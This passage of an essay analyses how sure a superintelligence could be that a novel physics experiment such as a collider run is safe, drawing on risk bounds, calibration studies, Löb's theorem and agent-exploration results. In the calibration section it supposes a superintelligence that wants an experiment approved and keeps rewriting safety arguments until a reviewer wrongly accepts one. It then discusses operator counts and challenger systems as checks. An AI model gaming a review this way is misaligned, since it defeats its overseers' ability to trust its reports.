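This is the equation for the total risk with different letters. The strong claim is the argument A, the failure rate y is the calculated risk P(X|A), the doubt x is P(¬A), and P(X|¬A) is set to 1. The flawed-argument floor is therefore x, so nobody can safely assume a risk below x, however small y is.

The expert needs 99.91 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ to treat a rate of 10⁻³ as established. By the same formula, a superintelligence that wanted people to accept a risk of 10⁻⁹ would have to justify 99.99999991 per cent confidence that the risk was below 10⁻¹⁰. These figures assume that P(X|¬A) = 1, which means that any flaw in the safety argument leads to disaster. Few physicists would accept that assumption for a collider, but a reasoner can use a lower value only if it has separate grounds for one.

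Successful trials lower the bound quickly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert who is 99 per cent sure that a failure rate is below 0.0005 must at first assume a rate of 0.0105. After only 50 trials without a failure, this falls to 0.00057, because a system that nearly always failed would not have passed them. Further successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being perfect. The trials must match the intended use, however, and an experiment with no natural equivalent has had no such trials before its first run, so the original bound still holds.

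British engineers met this difficulty in the early 1990s, when they had to justify the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The plant's safety case required the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it. An experiment that might trigger vacuum decay would have no such backup, because no shutdown system would help once the decay had begun.

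AI developers now face a similar problem when they argue that their own systems are safe to release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. This part had only seven components, but an assessor would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially in components that involve judgements about the future, and even harder for a whole safety case.

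They point out that their result depends on the argument's structure: the conclusion needs all seven components, and the doubts about them are independent. Separate argument legs for the same claim might leave less doubt. But an ordinary safety case is far from the figures in collider reports. For the total doubt to be as low as 10⁻⁹, each of the seven components could carry a doubt of only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

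Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which helps an outside reviewer. But models tend to share errors, so a panel could reproduce a mistake just as consistently as a correct estimate.

### How sure can anyone be?

*Infinite Certainty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a test for extreme confidence. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of a statement is claiming they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong roughly once. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought people might manage this with statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but not with statements like "53 is a prime number", if each needed its own reasoning. Confidence of 99.9999 per cent would require a million such statements, which would take about a year to say at 16 hours a day.

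In one story, a man agreed to pay $100 if 7 was not prime. He accepted the same bet on a series of other numbers, correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, and lost on 51, which is 3 × 17. Critics answer that he lost because he became careless, which is no reason to doubt his confidence in 7. A person may be justified in being extremely sure of one statement even if they can't list thousands of others that are just as certain.

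The critics seem right about 7 and 53, and their point favours a superintelligence, which would not get tired and could check millions of primes. But Yudkowsky's test still requires a reasoner to say which other statements are as certain as its own, and statements about prime numbers are the wrong comparison for a claim about a new kind of experiment.

Yudkowsky found an inconsistency in his own views. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the LHC did. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as authoritative as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He admitted he didn't know how to resolve this. Part of the answer may be that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. A physicist could expect thousands of flawed arguments among a million, but almost no disasters, if each disaster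 was very unlikely to begin with.

Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, turns this into a rule that someone who trusts an argument at 99 per cent can use it to lower a probability by at most a factor of a hundred. Such an argument can reduce a one in a million chance of disaster to about one in a hundred million, however small a figure the argument itself gives. Alexander was replying to people who had used cosmic rays to put the risk from the LHC at 10⁻²² or 10⁻²⁵. Their reasoning assumed, for example, that they were not on drugs, and he thought even that was less certain than their figures.

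A superintelligence could trust its arguments more than people can trust theirs, but the rule would still apply to it. To lower a one in a million chance of disaster to 10⁻¹⁵ with a single argument, it would have to be justified in being 99.9999999 per cent confident in that argument.

Tiny probabilities are sometimes well founded. Anyone can work out the chance that a ticket wins a billion-ticket lottery by counting the tickets, without having to be right a billion times in a row. Alexander adds an objection he calls devious, that an official might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If this counts as winning and is more likely than one in a billion, it accounts for most of a player's chance of winning.

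A superintelligence might argue that a dangerous law of physics is as unlikely to be true as a single lottery ticket is to win, because so many laws are possible. This could justify a very low probability for one particular law chosen arbitrarily in advance. But the experiment is dangerous if any dangerous law is true, so the superintelligence has to add up the probabilities of all of them, and nobody knows what share of the possible laws is dangerous. It also has to give some laws more weight than others, whereas a lottery player can treat every ticket as equally likely to win.

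### Proofs about one's own proofs

Mathematical logic also limits how far a reasoner that works by proof can establish its own reliability. Let T be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". To show that whatever it proves is true, T would have to prove □P → P for every statement P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if it can prove P.

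To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, one can write a sentence S that refers to itself and is provably equivalent to □S → P, or "if T can prove S, then P". The argument then goes as follows, and T can carry out every step:

1. If T can prove S, it can also prove □S → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T can prove S, it can also prove □S, by checking the proof.
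3. Together these give a proof of P, so □S → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption □P → P gives □S → P.
5. But that is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
6. T can therefore also prove □S, and by step 4 it can prove P.

If P is the statement "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. T can prove this only if it can also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

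Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot examine every proof the successor will ever produce, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the system T, Löb's theorem prevents the first AI from proving this. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, which T may be able to prove sound. But that successor could approve only a weaker one still, and after enough generations no weaker system would remain. They offered partial solutions but did not claim to have removed the obstacle.

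*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the algorithm consistently overpriced some recognisable class of statements, a trader could exploit this for ever, so the algorithm must eventually correct such a bias.

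Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge and are consistent with each other in the limit, and that the algorithm learns to trust its own later judgements. It avoids Löb's obstacle because it only has to give those judgements high probability, not prove them correct. This is an advance on the problem of self-trust, but the results describe the long run and do not limit how wrong the algorithm can be at any given time. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on serious problems. Like the guarantees for Solomonoff's ideal reasoner, these results offer little assurance about an experiment in which the first error could be fatal.

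These results don't determine the size of the flawed-argument floor. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it doesn't determine how often T is wrong. The theorem applies even if T is sound and therefore never wrong. Hardly any mathematicians doubt that arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A superintelligence could assign a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰ to its own system being inconsistent without contradicting any of these theorems.

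A superintelligence would need evidence such as a long record of successful use to justify a low probability of error. It could not justify one by proving its own soundness. Such a proof would be alarming, because a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

### Calibration and wanted conclusions

A reasoner is well calibrated if nine in ten of the statements it gives a 90 per cent probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. *Infinite Certainty* notes that people who call themselves 99 per cent confident are not right 99 per cent of the time. Language models have done better in some tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to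 predict whether they would know the answer to a question, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar weakness. The model was well calibrated on a standard set of exam questions after its initial training on text, but much less so after further training to make it a useful assistant. These models are far behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. The scores do show that calibration can depend on the kind of question and that training for another purpose can damage it.

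Tests of this sort also cannot measure probabilities as small as those that matter here. Even a perfect score on all 14,042 questions in the comparison by Kim and colleagues would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

A reasoner with a good record on neutral questions may also be less reliable when it cares about the answer. A superintelligence might want an experiment to go ahead because it wants the results, or because its training rewarded it for getting projects approved. It could then too easily accept an argument that the experiment is safe, even if it were right about almost everything else. John Ellis's remark that CERN's safety reviews were a foregone conclusion suggests that this bias comes naturally to people.

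A wanted conclusion can do harm even if every argument goes through the same strict check. Suppose a reviewer would wrongly accept a flawed argument once in a million times. A system that submits one flawed argument has a one in a million chance of getting it through. If it keeps rewriting the argument until the reviewer accepts one, and each attempt has the same independent chance, then after a million attempts the chance of success is

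1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The reviewer's error rate has not changed, but it no longer applies to the argument that reaches the public. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the system stops searching when it finds an argument for safety but continues when it finds an argument for danger. A superintelligence could search this way very quickly, so its operators would need to know how many arguments it had rejected, as well as the one it submitted.

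Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outside challengers to look for flaws in a safety case, since developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. The operators of a superintelligence could do the same by rewarding a second system only for showing that the experiment might be dangerous. If the challenger searched as hard as the first system and found nothing, the bias towards approval would be much less of a worry. But the challenger would still rely on the same evidence about physics as the first system.

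## How small must the remaining risk be before running the experiment is acceptable?

However well a superintelligence reasons, its safety argument will probably still have some chance of being flawed, and someone will have to decide whether to run the experiment anyway. That decision depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as how likely it is. A one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth is worth discussing, even though the same chance of a house fire hardly is.

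### A limit in expected deaths

Ord and colleagues measure the stakes in expected deaths, which means the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a society would accept at most l expected deaths from an experiment. About 6.5 × 10⁹ people were alive in 2008, so for a disaster that kills everyone,

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l.

The total risk, P(X), is never smaller than the flawed-argument floor, so the floor has to meet the same limit. Dividing by the population gives

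P(X|¬A)P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ l.

With today's population of more than eight billion, the constant would be about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If l is 1,000, the floor has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the LHC's safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|¬A), then has to be below 0.15 per cent. They think claiming this without a substantive argument would be too bold, and they could not find plausible values of l, P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) that met the limit without such an argument. A superintelligence that could justify a P(¬A) of 10⁻⁷ would meet the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ even if every flaw led to disaster.

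Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on these risks, thought it "absurd" to calculate expected deaths by multiplying such a small probability by the world's population. Kent defends the calculation with two standard principles of risk analysis: rational people dislike gambling with large losses, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. The main strangelet bound allows a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people over ten years of running RHIC. Together, the two principles imply that this risk is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, and Kent doubts that any government would have authorised a collider certain to do that.

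### Kent's criteria

Kent complained that hardly anyone had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, had given one earlier answer. According to a 1959 magazine interview, he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

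Kent's weakest criterion is that a risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one. For a population of six billion, this means a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. To set a limit for acceptable risk, he uses British rules on nuclear waste, which he reads as allowing at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

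Kent also discusses the "asteroid test", which some people at CERN and Brookhaven had considered. It allows an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which is about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent rejects the test, though he says many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

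The table shows how small P(X|¬A) must be to meet each standard if the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed and the experiment runs for one year.

| Standard | Limit on the total risk | Limit on P(X\|¬A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Kent, negligible risk | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kent, radiation rules | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |
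| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The standards differ enormously, and physics cannot determine which is right. Kent wanted society to agree on risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, so that the people who wanted its results would not also choose the standard. That advice seems just as good for a superintelligence that wants the results.

### Future people and repeated experiments

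The last row of the table counts people who would never be born. Kent assumes ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, over the billion years the Earth has left. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times his figure for the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. He presents this as a crude starting point and admits it is controversial. The estimate leaves out settlement of other planets, which would raise the number of lives at stake. If other inhabited worlds exist, vacuum decay would eventually destroy some of them too.

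Future people could also benefit from the experiment. Kent accepts that a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that the chance of this could be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. If the discovery might prevent extinction from another cause, the number of future lives appears on both sides and cancels, so one would compare the chance that the experiment saves humanity with the chance that it destroys humanity. Both chances may be tiny and poorly known, so people could use this comparison to justify almost any experiment unless its supporters explain how the benefit would come about. Kent adds that a benefit can make a risk worth taking but cannot make it negligible.

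A limit for one experiment is also too loose if many will follow. If each of a million experiments has an independent 10⁻⁹ chance of disaster, the chance that at least one causes it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³.

With 6.5 billion people, that is 6.5 expected deaths for a single experiment and about 6.5 million for the whole series. The total risk could be lower if the experiments share a possible flaw, but it can never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

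A superintelligence might perform experiments very quickly, so it would need to limit the total risk of the whole series. To keep the total for a million experiments below 10⁻⁹, it could allow each one a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. If it expected to continue forever, it could allow the first experiment half of the total risk, the second a quarter, and so on, which would leave the twentieth about a millionth.

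### What could justify a small P(X|¬A)?

Most mistakes in a safety proof don't make the machine dangerous, so P(X|¬A) should be well below 1. Meeting the limits in the table requires reasons to think it is much smaller still.

The record of past experiments is too short to show that the chance of disaster is below 0.15 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,000 comparable experiments that reached new conditions without causing a disaster, and physicists have built far fewer record-breaking accelerators than that. For disasters that kill everyone, the record is also biased, because only survivors can compile it.

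A better approach is to trace what else would have to go wrong if the argument failed. For example, a strangelet disaster at RHIC would require that strange matter is stable, that it can form stable lumps with a negative charge, and that collisions there can make them. Kent adds that a lump would have to survive the collisions that slow it down in ordinary matter and then absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction.

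Even if the safety argument is mistaken about how often collisions make strangelets, a disaster still requires the other conditions to hold. Suppose that, given such a mistake, the first three conditions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, each assuming that the ones before it hold. These figures are invented. Kent thinks the last two conditions would be plausible if the first three were true, so we can assign each a probability of 0.5. The product of all five is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limit of 0.15 per cent.

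This works less well if the mistake is a basic misunderstanding of the strong nuclear force, because the arguments against the first three conditions all depend on that force. If each of those conditions then had a probability of 0.3, the product would be about 0.7 per cent, above the limit. P(X|¬A) therefore depends heavily on which kind of flaw is most likely, and a deep theoretical error matters more than its frequency suggests.

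A superintelligence could search far more thoroughly than people can for ways that a flaw in the safety argument could lead to disaster. It could suppose each assumption false in turn, look for the smallest change to known physics that would make the experiment dangerous, and check whether existing measurements or cosmic rays already rule that change out. For the Castle Bravo nuclear test, this exercise should have shown a high probability of disaster if the argument was flawed, because leaving out reactions that feed the explosion makes the predicted yield too low. For many calculation errors, that probability would be almost zero.

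Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment, with the teams repeatedly criticising each other's work. The red team's work is particularly useful for estimating P(X|¬A). Checking the proof shows how likely it is to contain a flaw, but a long, failed search for a route to disaster suggests that many flaws would be harmless. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a risk estimate against any smaller, more common accidents it predicts. This test would not help with vacuum decay, which has no smaller version to look for.

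If the report has already used cosmic rays to show that the experiment is safe, a flaw in that reasoning may also mean that they are no longer evidence for a low P(X|¬A). The map covers only flaws that the superintelligence can describe, so it does not help with undiscovered physics.

### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world. They also describe their method as a weak form of ordinary decision theory, so if it gave wrong answers, decision theory itself would be wrong.

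What matters for a decision is the difference between two risks:

P(X if the experiment runs) − P(X if it does not).

It is reasonable to treat this difference as zero for a pencil, but less so for an experiment that creates entirely new conditions, where the dangerous mechanism might be one that nobody has thought of. Before anyone knew about nuclear reactions, a chemist would have seen no plausible way to destroy a city with a few kilograms of metal. Pencils also have a very long safety record, which Ord and colleagues do not mention. People have dropped them countless times, and natural objects fall constantly. An experiment without precedent has no such record, and a superintelligence should not conclude that the two risks cancel just because it cannot think of a mechanism.

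### Who has to supply the evidence?

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell have disagreed about a similar problem outside physics. Some arguments for giving great weight to the distant future assume that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for a very long time. Thorstad found the case for this assumption inconclusive. Chappell replied that it need not be conclusive, because a hypothesis with enormous stakes can dominate the expected value even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. A critic therefore has to show that its probability is negligible, not just low.

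Thorstad objects to simply assuming the 1 per cent. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols, to which he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many such hypotheses exclude each other, so most of them must be very improbable. He wants substantial evidence before anyone gives a strong and implausible claim more than a trivial probability.

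Chappell replies that he used the 1 per cent figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who start with a much lower one. He also denies that one side's starting probabilities are justified by default while the other has to prove its case.

A defender of a collider could use Thorstad's point to object that Ord and colleagues have no evidence for the one in a thousand they assign to P(X|¬A). The objection is fair, and it would be decisive if the disaster were made up. But vacuum decay has some support, because the best current measurements favour a vacuum that can decay, whether or not an experiment could trigger it. P(X|¬A) also covers every route to disaster, so it can be much larger than the probability of any one of them.

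Chappell seems right about what a defender of the experiment must show. Calling disaster unlikely is not enough when the highest acceptable risk is 0.15 per cent, let alone 10⁻¹¹. But a critic who wants to stop the experiment cannot rely on an invented figure either. When neither side has evidence for its number, there is a good case for delaying the experiment while someone looks for some, provided the delay does little harm.

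### Running, waiting and taking smaller steps

Suppose ten more years of study would reduce the floor from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. With 6.5 billion people, waiting would avoid about 640 expected deaths, so running the experiment now would be right only if going ten years without its results would do more harm than that. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives raises the expected loss avoided to about ten billion lives. Waiting is also the reversible choice, because people can still run the experiment later but can't undo vacuum decay.

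A superintelligence might do ten years of theoretical work in a few days, so it would have little excuse for running the experiment before finishing that work. Waiting for new telescopes or measurements would take longer. Delay is less useful if only the experiment itself could supply the missing evidence, and it could be harmful if a less careful group would run the experiment in the meantime.

Kent suggests more theoretical research, perhaps along with a cautious series of experiments to test the new physics before the full one. He thinks this could almost certainly have greatly reduced the risk bounds for RHIC. Smaller steps help most when warning signs appear before the danger. If a new particle causes corrections to the theory's predictions that grow as the square of the energy, they will be about 6 per cent at a quarter of the particle's energy scale and 25 per cent at half of it, so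 a careful experimenter would see the theory failing.

Scaling up an experiment in steps gives less protection when the danger begins at a sharp threshold. Strumia estimates that about a thousand Higgs particles acting together could start vacuum decay, while a smaller bubble would collapse. An experimenter could use the collapsing bubbles to check the theory, but a successful test with 500 particles would not show that 1,000 were safe. If the smaller experiments produced no warning signs and did not change the plan, the final experiment would be as dangerous as if it had been run first.

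Never running the experiment avoids its risk, but people lose whatever they would have learned from it. Kent says strict limits might permanently rule out some interesting experiments, and that we may just have to live with that. He does not expect such limits to stop ordinary life, and would reconsider them if someone showed that they did.

### The cost of trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that choose actions, receive rewards between 0 and 1, and learn how the world works as they go. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. Researchers often assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues proved that, without this assumption, an asymptotically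 optimal agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The proof starts from the fact that an agent can never rule out that an action will bring more reward than it has so far. Suppose the agent has tried an action n times and stops. In some possible world that matches all its observations so far, one more attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. An agent that has to do well in every possible world must therefore try again, so it tries every action infinitely often. If one action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. With ε at 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 37 per cent after a billion attempts and 0.005 per cent after ten billion.

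The theorem assumes that a computer can simulate the true world, including chance events, and that no course of action in that world leads to almost maximum reward forever. It also assumes that opportunities for destruction keep recurring in situations the agent could recognise, with a chance that never drops below some fixed ε. "Incapacitated" means that such opportunities have ended. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities.

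The theorem applies to a policy of eventually trying every experiment, however often earlier attempts have disappointed. It does not measure how dangerous any single experiment is. It would not apply to a superintelligence that kept its total risk within a fixed limit, because the risk it was permitted to take would shrink with each experiment. But such a superintelligence could not be guaranteed to find the best course of action in every possible world.

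An agent that only maximises its expected reward may stop exploring of its own accord. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never changes. Trying the doubtful action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent then sensibly gives up, although the action might still have given a reward later.

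### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without anyone listing them. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. It can also ask a mentor, perhaps a person, to choose its action, and it always does so if every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

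To see why this agent is cautious, take any event E that has never happened. Some possible world behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then pays nothing for ever. No observation made before E can rule it out. If β is close enough to 1, that world stays among the models the agent considers, and the agent avoids causing E. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that it never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

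1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start, and c is the probability of the disastrous copy divided by that of the true world.

The guarantee could require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.5 and c is one in a thousand (both invented), limiting the chance of failure to 10⁻⁹ requires the agent to consider models covering all but 5 × 10⁻¹³ of its belief. The guarantee also requires that the true world is among the agent's models, that a program with limited time and memory can tell from the agent's history whether an action counts as E, and that the agent's real rewards always stay above some minimum greater than zero. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and the full method would need too much computation to be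 practical.

The theorem protects against good surprises as well as bad ones, because the agent cannot tell them apart in advance. The first run of a new kind of collider would be an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic superintelligence would probably never start one on its own. Its mentor still could, and the theorem does not protect against a disaster the mentor causes. If the mentor is a group of human physicists, they would have to estimate P(X|¬A) themselves before switching the machine on.
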